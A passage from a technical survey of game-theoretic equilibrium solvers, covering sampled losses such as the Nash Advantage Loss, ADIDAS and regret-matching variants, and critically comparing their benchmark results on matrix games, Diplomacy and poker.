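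A user of magnetic mirror descent could start at a high temperature and lower it, or keep the temperature fixed and move the magnet to the current strategies from time to time. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains game-playing networks with this algorithm, reports no known convergence proof for either version. Perolat and colleagues' proof for moving reference strategies assumes that the players fully solve each modified game before the reference moves.

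Sokota and colleagues extend the linear rate to sequential games by running the algorithm on strategies for the whole tree. Running it separately at each decision point is simpler and suits neural networks better. Any fixed point of this version is an agent QRE, in which players use softmax responses at every decision point. The evidence that play converges to one is experimental.

### A loss that sampling does not bias

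To escape the bias altogether, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras replaced the Nash gap with a different loss. They start from Nash's condition that a player who mixes actions in equilibrium must earn the same from each of them. If every player gives positive probability to every action, a profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when all of each player's actions pay the same. The loss measures how unequal the payoffs are:

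$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_i \left\| g_i - \bar{g}_i \mathbf{1} \right\|^2.$$

Here $g_i$ is the vector of expected payoffs of player $i$'s actions, $\bar{g}_i$ is the plain average of its entries, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras also allow a separate weight for each player.)

In the running game, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(5q - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(5p - 2)^2.$$

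This is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium, and gradient descent goes straight there from uniform play instead of circling.

Subtracting the average is a linear operation that projects the payoff vector onto the directions in which probabilities can change while still adding up to one. Earlier losses needed either a maximum or a projection onto the set of probability distributions, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neither operation is linear, so both turn unbiased payoff estimates into biased loss estimates.

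The square is not linear either, so if $Y$ is random, the average of $Y^2$ is generally larger than the square of the average of $Y$. The standard remedy is to multiply two independent samples, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, because the average of $Y_1 Y_2$ is exactly the square of the average of $Y$. The algorithm therefore estimates each player's payoffs twice, from independent samples, subtracts the average from both estimates and takes their dot product.

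Suppose Column plays the equilibrium strategy (2/5, 3/5), so Row's part of the loss should be zero. If the sample is Column's first action, Row's payoffs minus their average are (1.5, −1.5). If it is the second, they are (−1, 1). The average squared length of these vectors is 3, when it should be zero. The dot product of the vectors from two independent samples is 4.5 with probability 0.16, 2 with probability 0.36 and −3 with probability 0.48, which averages to the correct value of zero.

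### Equilibria that leave actions out

Many equilibria have a positive loss because some actions have probability zero and pay less than the others. In the game with three actions for Row, those actions pay 0, −1/2 and −1/2 at the equilibrium that the sampled Nash gap missed, and the loss there is 1/6.

Gemp, Marris and Piliouras solve this with entropy bonuses, which give every action positive probability in equilibrium. They add the derivative of the bonus, $-\tau(\ln x_i(a) + 1)$, to each action's payoff before subtracting the average. The algorithm can compute this term exactly from the player's own strategy, so the term introduces no bias. The new loss $\mathcal{L}^\tau$ is zero when $u_i(a, x_{-i}) - \tau \ln x_i(a)$ is the same for all of a player's actions. Solving for $x_i(a)$ gives the softmax formula, so the zeros of the loss are exactly the QREs.

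A low loss at a low temperature guarantees an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and equal weights for all players, no player can gain more than

$$\varepsilon \le \tau \ln\left(\prod_i m_i\right) + \sqrt{2n\, \mathcal{L}^\tau(x)}.$$

The first term comes from the entropy bonuses, and the second comes from not having reached a QRE exactly. With seven players and 21 actions each, the logarithm is 21.3. To make each term 0.01, the temperature must be about 0.0005 and the loss about 0.000007.

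At such a temperature, the loss is very hard to minimise. In a QRE, an action that pays 0.1 less than the best action is about $e^{-200}$ times as likely to be played. The slope of the entropy term is proportional to $\tau/x_i(a)$, so it becomes enormous as the action's probability approaches its equilibrium value. The guarantee is therefore most useful at moderate temperatures, where ε is larger.

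### Saddle points

Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, and with three or more players this can happen far from equilibrium. Suppose three players each have two actions. The second action always gives a payoff of 0. The first gives 3/4 if the other two players match each other and −5/4 if they don't.

Under uniform play, the other two players choose the same action half the time, so the first action earns −1/4 on average. Any player could gain 1/8 by switching to the second action. The loss without entropy bonuses is 3/32, yet its gradient is zero because a change in one player's strategy doesn't change what either action earns for anyone. Each of the others still faces one uniform opponent, so their opponents still match half the time. If all three play the first action more often, matches become more likely and the loss falls. It reaches zero when each plays the first action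 three quarters of the time.

Uniform play is a saddle point of this loss, which is flat there but slopes downwards further along some directions. Sampling noise eventually pushes gradient descent off a saddle point, but progress is slow until then. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras examined small games cut out of several larger sequential games and found that points with zero gradient were less likely to be local minima when their gap was large. This is encouraging because noise can push descent away from a saddle point more easily than out of a local minimum, but it does not rule out bad local minima in other games.

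Gemp, Marris and Piliouras avoid getting stuck by searching the whole strategy space with bandit algorithms, which divide it into cells, sample the loss in each and subdivide the promising ones. They prove convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium in games with any number of players, provided that all QREs are isolated in a technical sense. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the error introduced by the entropy bonuses, the error after $T$ samples shrinks like $T^{-1/(nm + 4)}$. In the running game, that is $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many samples. With seven players and 21 actions, the exponent is $-1/151$, and halving the error takes about $10^{45}$ times as many. Global convergence is therefore possible, but this method is not practical for large games.

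### Reducing the variance

Multiplying two noisy estimates multiplies their noise. With seven players, 21 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the true loss without entropy bonuses lies between 0 and 37. If each estimate uses only one payoff, the algorithm has to multiply that payoff by 21, and a single estimate of the loss can range from −147 to 2,940.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, avoid the product with a substitute called the Nash Advantage Loss. As Nanjing University's *Research Update (XVI)* (2025) explains, gradient descent needs an unbiased estimate only of the gradient and not of the loss itself. Meng and colleagues therefore designed the loss to have a simple gradient. Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban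 Network Security Games*, give it as

$$\nabla_{x_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NAL}}^{\tau} = -g_i^\tau + \left( \sum_a \hat{x}_i(a)\, g_i^\tau(a) \right) \mathbf{1},$$

where $g_i^\tau$ is the vector of payoffs including the entropy term and $\hat{x}_i$ is any strategy, used as a baseline. The gradient is zero when all of these payoffs are equal, which is again the condition for a QRE. It is linear in the payoffs, so one sample per player is enough.

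The formula also shows how close this method is to the learning algorithms. The baseline shifts all of a player's entries by the same amount, so it favours no action, and each player follows the gradient of their own payoff plus entropy bonus. To obtain this gradient from a loss, the software treats the payoffs as constants when it differentiates.

The update is generally not descent on any fixed function of the players' strategies. In matching pennies without entropy bonuses, it would be plain gradient ascent by both players, which spirals away from the equilibrium. Each player's update uses only that player's own payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled, and Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result applies to it in the limit of small steps and exact payoffs. Lower variance makes each step more reliable, but an unbiased gradient alone does not guarantee that play reaches a QRE.

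Zhuang and colleagues adapt the method to games with too many actions to list. In their security games, an attacker chooses a route through a city's road network while a team of defenders chooses which roads to guard. A neural network builds each route one junction at a time, so the probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its turns. They show that the loss has the same meaning in this form. To keep the network from settling too early on a few routes, they sometimes remove a likely action it has just sampled and have it sample again from the rest.

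### How many payoffs each step reads

The table compares the methods for $n$ players with $m$ actions each, and for the seven-player, 21-bot version of Diplomacy. The sampled methods look up the payoff of each of a player's actions against the other players' sampled actions.

| Method | Payoffs per step | Seven players, 21 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gambit's logit solver | $n m^n$ | 12.6 billion |
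| Descent on NashD | $n m^n$ | 12.6 billion |
| ADIDAS | $n(n-1)m^2$ | 18,522 |
| Unbiased loss, value only | $2nm$ | 294 |
| Nash Advantage Loss | $nm$ | 147 |
| RM or FTRL | $nm$ | 147 |

Magnetic mirror descent needs the same payoffs as FTRL, but its convergence theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games with exact expectations. Reading a single payoff per estimate reduces the last three entries to 14, 7 and 7 but increases the variance.

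The figure for the unbiased loss covers only computing the loss's value. The gradient also depends on how each player's payoffs respond to every other player's strategy, so it involves the same pairwise tables as ADIDAS. An algorithm that fills in these tables completely reads about as many payoffs per step as ADIDAS.

Even so, ADIDAS can take about 680,000 steps before it has read as many payoffs as the full table contains. The advantage is smaller if the players are interchangeable and the solver looks for an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. Gemp and colleagues calculate that each step then needs fewer than $m^2 = 441$ of the 21-bot game's 888,030 distinct entries, so about 2,000 steps take as many reads as going through every entry once.

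## Which methods come closest to equilibrium on benchmark games?

In two-player zero-sum games small enough to fit in memory, recent versions of regret matching+ (RM+) can reduce the Nash gap to about a billionth within a few hundred iterations. Results vary much more in games with more players or general payoffs. Plain regret matching (RM) does well on some of these benchmarks and fails on others, including some where gradient-based solvers succeed. But the three main studies of many-player games use plain RM as a baseline and omit RM+, and the largest recent test of RM+ variants omits gradient-based solvers.

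### The matrix games

Gemp and colleagues ran the widest set of many-player tests when they introduced ADIDAS, which uses sampled gradient descent to follow a path of quantal response equilibria. The table lists their main benchmarks.

| Game | Players | Actions each | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Shapley | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| GAMUT D7 | 6 | 5 | 15,625 |
| Colonel Blotto, 3 fields | 4 | 66 | 19 million |
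| Colonel Blotto, 4 fields | 3 | 286 | 23 million |
| Diplomacy with 5 bots | 7 | 5 | 78,125 |
| Diplomacy with 21 bots | 7 | 21 | 1.8 billion |

The modified Shapley game is tiny but awkward. Each cell below gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 1, −1/2 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Row: 2** | 1/2, 0 | 1, −1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: 3** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 | 1, −1/2 |

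Row wants to match Column's number, and Column wants to be one ahead of Row, so their best responses cycle. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. Every pair of pure strategies has a Nash gap of at least 1. Since most solvers start from uniform play, Gemp and colleagues used random starting strategies for this game.

D7 comes from GAMUT, a collection of game generators for testing solvers. Its payoffs are random and correlated between players, and earlier work had identified it as especially hard.

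In Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among several fields. Whoever places the most coins on a field wins it, and the aim is to win more fields than anyone else. There are 66 ways to divide the coins among three fields and 286 among four.

The bots in the Diplomacy games are snapshots from different stages of a training run.

### Shapley's game and D7

On the modified Shapley game, RM stalled or moved away from equilibrium, depending on the version. Simultaneous gradient ascent, in which every player follows the gradient of their own payoff, made some progress. On D7, RM diverged and gradient ascent stalled. ADIDAS lowered the gap substantially in both games.

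Sampling noise does not explain RM's failure on D7. Gemp and colleagues also ran RM with exact expected payoffs and scored its average strategies, and neither change prevented the failure.

Noise did affect the gradient-based solver. With a fixed temperature and exact payoffs, the solver reached a very low gap on D7. With one sample per step and a running average of earlier samples, the gap fell only a little, and a thousand samples per step reduced it further. These results are consistent with the bias that a softmax response to noisy payoffs introduces.

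### Colonel Blotto

The simple algorithms did better on Blotto, where RM and gradient ascent both quickly reached a low gap in some tests. According to the paper, no-regret approaches begin to fail at this scale, but according to one of its captions, gradient ascent "converges quickly in these Blotto games". ADIDAS also did well, particularly when it reused earlier payoff estimates instead of starting afresh at every step.

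The comparison with exact solvers is more one-sided. Gemp and colleagues gave six solvers from the Gambit package an hour each on the four-player game. None found the kind of equilibrium the researchers wanted, in which all four players use the same strategy. One solver did find equilibria without randomisation, in which two players put all their coins on the same field and the other two each take a field of their own. There are 36 ways to assign the players and fields. Another classical method, by Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson, had an estimated running time of 53,000 hours, or about six years.

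With more time, Gambit's logit solver returned a profile with a gap of 0.066 after 101 minutes, while ADIDAS reached a lower gap in about three minutes. Part of the 0.066 arises because the logit solver was set to stop at a temperature of 1, where players still randomise a good deal, so it returned a quantal response equilibrium. But following the path to lower temperatures would have taken Gambit even longer.

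RM was much faster than ADIDAS in another game, based on the El Farol bar problem. Ten players each decide whether to go to a bar, which is worth more than staying at home unless too many others go. Both methods found the same mixed equilibrium. El Farol is a potential game, so this result is weak evidence of how RM behaves in games like D7.

### Choosing among Diplomacy bots

With five bots to choose from, the Diplomacy game's payoff table has only 330 distinct entries because the seats are interchangeable. Estimating every win rate in the table to within 0.01 would take about 73,000 games. ADIDAS brought the estimated gap close to zero in just under 7,000 iterations of 50 samples each, or nearly 350,000 samples, so filling in the whole table would have taken less work.

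A version without an entropy bonus got stuck at a local minimum with a positive gap. In two other five-bot games, many of the algorithms quickly reached a gap near zero. Their final values hardly differed, so Gemp and colleagues ranked settings by how soon the gap fell below 0.01.

In Diplomacy with 21 bots, ADIDAS used sampling to reach a stable estimated gap below 0.03 in fewer than 100 iterations, with less than 2.5% of the games needed to fill in the payoff table. It took 10 samples per iteration and repeated each game seven times. The simulations ran on a pool of 1,000 workers, and a single game took between three minutes and three hours, so the number of games is a better measure of the computation required than the solver's running time.

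Without an entropy bonus, the strategies moved erratically, and with the temperature fixed at 1, they hardly left uniform play. Lowering the temperature automatically worked better than either. Bots from later in training ended up with more probability, as one would expect if training had improved them.

The gap reported for the 21-bot game is estimated from the algorithm's own running averages, because computing it exactly would require the full table. The successful version used Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness from the one that defines quantal response equilibria, and Gemp and colleagues leave open whether its path ends at the same equilibrium. They report no RM or gradient ascent runs on this game, so the result shows that ADIDAS can work at this size but not that the simpler methods fail.

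The paper also calls the use of no-regret learning in Diplomacy search "brittle", citing the failures on Shapley's game and D7. In Gray and colleagues' Diplomacy search, RM's average strategies came close to equilibrium in each turn's small game.

### How fair were these comparisons?

Gemp and colleagues use the label "FTRL" (follow-the-regularised-leader) for simultaneous gradient ascent, and they tried two ways of keeping the strategies valid. The entropy version is multiplicative weights, which is a form of FTRL, but the Euclidean version is projected gradient ascent, which is not. They report whichever settings worked best, so a curve labelled "FTRL" may show either algorithm.

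ADIDAS also had more settings to tune. The paper lists five learning rates, three rates for the running averages, two thresholds for lowering the temperature, two ways of projecting gradients and two ways of updating strategies. If every combination was tried, there were 120 versions of ADIDAS with automatic cooling. Gradient ascent shares only some of these settings, so it had at most 20 versions, and RM has nothing to tune. The plots for most games show averages over ten runs at the best settings. Gemp and colleagues defend this by saying that users would run several settings in parallel. That is reasonable, but the computation for all those runs should then be counted. Trying 120 settings one after another at three minutes each would take six hours, compared with 101 minutes for Gambit.

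Plotting the gap against iterations also favours ADIDAS, because it reads more payoffs per iteration than RM. On D7, ADIDAS looks up 750 payoffs per sample, while RM looks up 30. In Blotto, where the solver looks for one strategy that all players share, the ratio is up to 66 with four players and up to 286 with three. Plotting the gap against payoffs read would not help RM on D7, where it diverges, but it could change the ranking in Blotto.

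Most of the plots show current strategies. The researchers left averaged and exact versions of RM out of the Blotto plots because both had already failed on D7. Those failures are enough to argue that RM is unreliable across games, but the plots don't show how close the best version of RM comes to equilibrium in Blotto.

The most important omission is RM+ and its predictive versions. RM can be exponentially slower than RM+ in potential games, so a failure of RM is weak evidence about RM+. Nobody has proved that RM+ would do better on D7 or Shapley's game, though this would be easy to test. The only equilibrium of Shapley's game uses every action, which is difficult for this kind of algorithm.

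The paper's formula for the gap adds up the players' gains, while the published code for games without symmetry averages them. In a six-player game like D7, the sum is six times the average. This does not affect comparisons within one plot, but it makes comparisons with values from other papers risky.

### Descent on the unbiased loss

In 2024, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras used the same four Shapley, D7 and Blotto games to test a loss that can be estimated from samples without bias. They minimised it with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and compared the results with those of ADIDAS, RM and the algorithm they again call FTRL.

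Descent performed especially well on the modified Shapley game. The loss there curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, as it does in the running game.

In Blotto, the gap became low but did not reach zero. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras attribute this to saddle points. Another reason may be that they ran the tests without an entropy bonus. Without one, the loss is positive at an equilibrium that leaves out actions with lower payoffs. If Blotto's symmetric equilibrium leaves out such ways to divide the coins, descent would move towards a point slightly different from that equilibrium.

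Meng and colleagues report that their Nash Advantage Loss converges significantly faster than the other algorithms they tested and lowers the variance of the estimated loss by several orders of magnitude. The reduction reached six orders of magnitude in some large games, according to Nanjing University. Variance does not measure distance from equilibrium, so these reductions do not show how much closer the strategies got.

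Using the same loss, Zhuang and colleagues report better results than established baselines on their road-network security games, with both small and large action sets. These games are all zero-sum, so they do not test the method on general payoffs.

### Random games can flatter a solver

Wang and colleagues compared gradient descent on their NashD function with regret matching and fictitious play. They rescaled all payoffs to between 0 and 1, ran every algorithm for 1,000 iterations and measured the largest gain available to any player.

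The first tests used random games with two to six players and 10 actions per player. There were 100 games for each number of players, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. NashD had the lowest average error at every size, although a specialised algorithm for two-player games did about as well on those games. RM failed in most cases. Oddly, the approximations sometimes improved as the number of players increased.

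A short calculation suggests why. If all opponents play uniformly, the payoff of each action is an average of 10 random numbers in the two-player game and 100,000 in the six-player game. Averages of 100,000 numbers are nearly identical, so a player who leaves uniform play can expect to gain only about 0.0014 with six players, compared with 0.14 with two. Uniform play is already a good approximation in the largest games, and a solver can score well there by staying close to it. RM tends to move away from it because it drops every action whose total regret is not positive. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that random games do not represent other kinds of games well.

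The GAMUT tests are more informative because their games have structure. Wang and colleagues ran 100 instances of each game type, with three to five players in the many-player group. NashD performed best on nine types, including congestion games, majority voting and a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Fictitious play did fairly well in most games. Wang and colleagues concluded that RM is not a proper Nash solver in general games.

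NashD's win over RM in the prisoner's dilemma is strange, though. Defecting always pays more than cooperating, so after one round of uniform play, defecting has positive regret and cooperating has negative regret. From the second round on, the usual form of RM defects with certainty, which is the exact equilibrium. NashD can only approach that point because it turns its parameters into probabilities with a softmax function. Wang and colleagues must therefore have implemented or scored RM differently. They cite Hart and Mas-Colell's paper, whose main procedure is designed to switch actions slowly, and they do not say whether they measured average or current strategies. Using that procedure or measuring average strategies could account for the result.

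Congestion games are potential games, in which alternating RM+ is guaranteed to converge. Alternating RM+ would therefore have been a natural method to compare, but this study does not include it either.

### When every payoff comes from a sample

The ranking of RM variants depends on whether players use exact expected payoffs. Zhang, Lerer and Brown (2022), in *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization*, introduced greedy weights, a rule that sets each round's weight during the run. They compared it with RM, RM+ and Linear RM, which weights round $t$ by $t$, and also tested alternating updates and optimism.

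After each round, the rule picks the weight that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\phi = \sum_i \sum_a \left[\bar{r}_i(a)\right]_+^2.$$

Here $\bar{r}_i(a)$ is player $i$'s weighted average regret for action $a$. The search for the best weight needs no new payoffs, since it only combines regrets the algorithm has already computed.

In the running game, both players start from uniform play, and in round two Row plays the first action and Column the second. Row does badly and regrets not having played the second action. If both rounds count equally, $\phi$ is about 0.80 and the average strategies have a Nash gap of 1. The greedy rule instead gives round one a weight of 1 and round two a weight of 0.15, which lowers $\phi$ to 0.10 and the gap to 0.43. The same weight applies to the regret totals, so it also affects the players' next strategies.

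Zhang, Lerer and Brown tested the methods on 10 random two-player zero-sum games. When players sampled a single action each round, no earlier variant converged faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. After about 1,000 iterations, greedy weights had less than a tenth of the regret of the other methods, even after allowing for the extra time per iteration. RM+ lost its usual advantage in this setting because resetting totals to zero works poorly with noisy payoffs.

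With exact expected payoffs, greedy weights combined with optimism beat many, but not all, of the older variants. The choice of method therefore depends on how much computation each round takes. In a two-player game of moderate size, computing exact payoffs is practical and RM+ is attractive, but with seven players it usually takes too much computation.

In random games with general payoffs, greedy weights again converged much faster than the alternatives and usually found solutions with higher total payoffs. But Zhang, Lerer and Brown measured distance from correlated equilibrium in these games, so their results don't show how close the players' separate average strategies are to a Nash equilibrium. The method's main guarantee is still a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and like other greedy methods, it can be slower than plain RM on some games.

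### Two-player sequential games

The evidence for solvers based on regret matching is much stronger in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Nguyen and colleagues tested six of these solvers on 15 games in November 2026, running each inside counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) with alternating updates.

The games belong to seven families, including three-card Kuhn poker, six-card Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. Leduc has 936 decision points here instead of 288, because cards of the same rank but different suits count as different. Larger versions of Leduc have 9 or 13 ranks. In Liar's Dice, players bid on the dice on the table while seeing only their own. Battleship is a small version of the guessing game, and pursuit–evasion is a five-turn chase. The last family is three endgames from no-limit Texas hold'em, the largest with about 6.7 million decision points.

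Nguyen and colleagues recorded how many iterations each solver needed to bring exploitability, defined here as half the Nash gap, below a thousandth, a millionth and a billionth. They counted a target as reached when either the current strategies or a heavily weighted average met it. On most games, the two performed similarly, with the weighted average usually slightly better, and both did much better than a plain average.

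The main comparison was between half prediction, which adds half of the latest regrets as a forecast, and full prediction, which was previously the strongest solver on most games outside poker. The table shows the number of iterations full prediction needed divided by the number half prediction needed, so a value above 1 means half prediction needed fewer.

| Game | Decision points | To reach 0.001 | To reach one millionth | To reach one billionth |
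|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Pursuit–evasion | 2,100 | 3.17 | 65.9 | over 312 |
| Liar's Dice, 5 sides | 5,120 | 2.47 | 8.21 | 4.03 |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 9,288 | 1.00 | 0.52 | neither |
| Battleship | 81,027 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Largest hold'em endgame | 6.7 million | 1.31 | neither | neither |

In pursuit–evasion, half prediction reached an equilibrium gap of one billionth after 160 iterations, while full prediction had not reached it after 50,000. In Battleship, full prediction needed only about a third to a half as many iterations as half prediction. Across the 33 combinations of game and target where at least one of the two solvers reached the target, half prediction was faster in 20, slower in 6 and tied in 7.

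Nguyen and colleagues then ranked all six solvers on the 33 combinations that at least three of them reached. Ties count for every solver involved.

| Solver | First by iterations | Top three by iterations | First by time | Top three by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half prediction | 10 | 28 | 14 | 30 |
| One-third prediction | 10 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| Full prediction | 3 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| Discounted with prediction | 6 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
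| Increasing-regret | 2 | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Discounted | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The discounted solvers shrink old regrets a little before adding new ones. The version without prediction was the fastest on the hold'em endgames, as earlier poker experiments suggested, but it rarely did well elsewhere. The version with half prediction is the safest choice across all the games, though not the best for every one. The increasing-regret version has strong guarantees but did worse, partly because each iteration takes longer.

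Each solver ran once per game. The algorithms are deterministic, so repeating a run would not change the iteration counts, though it could change the times slightly. The 33 comparisons are not fully independent, because four of the games are versions of Liar's Dice and three are versions of Leduc poker. The discounted solvers used the same averaging weights as the others instead of the weights their designers recommend, which may have helped or hurt them. Nguyen and colleagues both introduced and tested half prediction, so a test by another group would be useful.

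### Mirror descent and policy gradients

None of the six solvers in that test is a form of FTRL or mirror descent on the strategies themselves. For that comparison, Nguyen and colleagues cite 2019 experiments in which RM-based solvers substantially outperformed optimistic mirror descent on sequential benchmark games, even though optimistic mirror descent has better worst-case guarantees. Part of the difficulty with optimistic mirror descent is finding learning rates that suit every decision point.

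Better engineering can narrow the difference. The excessive gap technique, a gradient-based method, was competitive with CFR and its variants on large endgames that the poker program Libratus had faced. Sokota and colleagues reported that magnetic mirror descent was competitive with CFR in games small enough to store in tables. Matching basic CFR is easier than matching the predictive solvers in the 15-game test.

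The comparison changes again when a neural network has to replace the tables. *Nash Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that CFR usually needs an explicit model of the game to move through the tree. Policy-gradient methods instead learn from complete plays, by making actions that led to good results more likely. *Nash Policy Gradient* adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, which it updates during training. It reports exploitability comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods that learn without a game model.

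Few games used to be both large enough to need a neural network and small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. Researchers have since released code that computes it exactly for five games with millions of decision points, including Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks, and a 3×3 version of the board game Dark Hex. On these games, neural methods based on CFR have not outperformed generic policy-gradient methods. So the advantage of tabular RM-based solvers does not automatically carry over to neural networks, where errors in the network can matter more than the update rule.

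The table summarises the results by type of game.

| Game class | Methods compared | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Shapley and D7 | ADIDAS, RM, gradient ascent | Nash gap | ADIDAS lowered the gap in both; RM failed in both; gradient ascent made progress only on Shapley |
| Colonel Blotto, 3 and 4 players | ADIDAS, RM, gradient ascent, Gambit (4 players) | Nash gap | ADIDAS did well in both; RM and gradient ascent were quick in some cases; Gambit was much slower |
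| El Farol, 10 players | ADIDAS, RM | Nash gap | Both found the same equilibrium, RM much faster |
| Diplomacy with 21 bots | Versions of ADIDAS only | Estimated Nash gap | Below 0.03 with under 2.5% of the games needed to fill the table |
| Shapley, D7 and Blotto | Descent on the unbiased loss, ADIDAS, RM, gradient ascent | Nash gap or largest single gain | Descent was strong on Shapley and left a small gap in Blotto |
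| Random and GAMUT games | NashD, fictitious play, RM | Largest single gain | NashD led on 10-action random games and nine many-player GAMUT types; the RM baseline is doubtful |
| Random zero-sum games, sampled play | Greedy weights, RM, RM+, Linear RM | Exploitability | Greedy weights were ahead by about a factor of ten |
| 15 sequential zero-sum games | Six RM-based solvers | Half the Nash gap | Half prediction was best overall; discounting was fastest in hold'em endgames |
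| Sequential zero-sum games with neural networks | Policy gradients, CFR-based methods | Exploitability | CFR-based methods did not outperform policy gradients |
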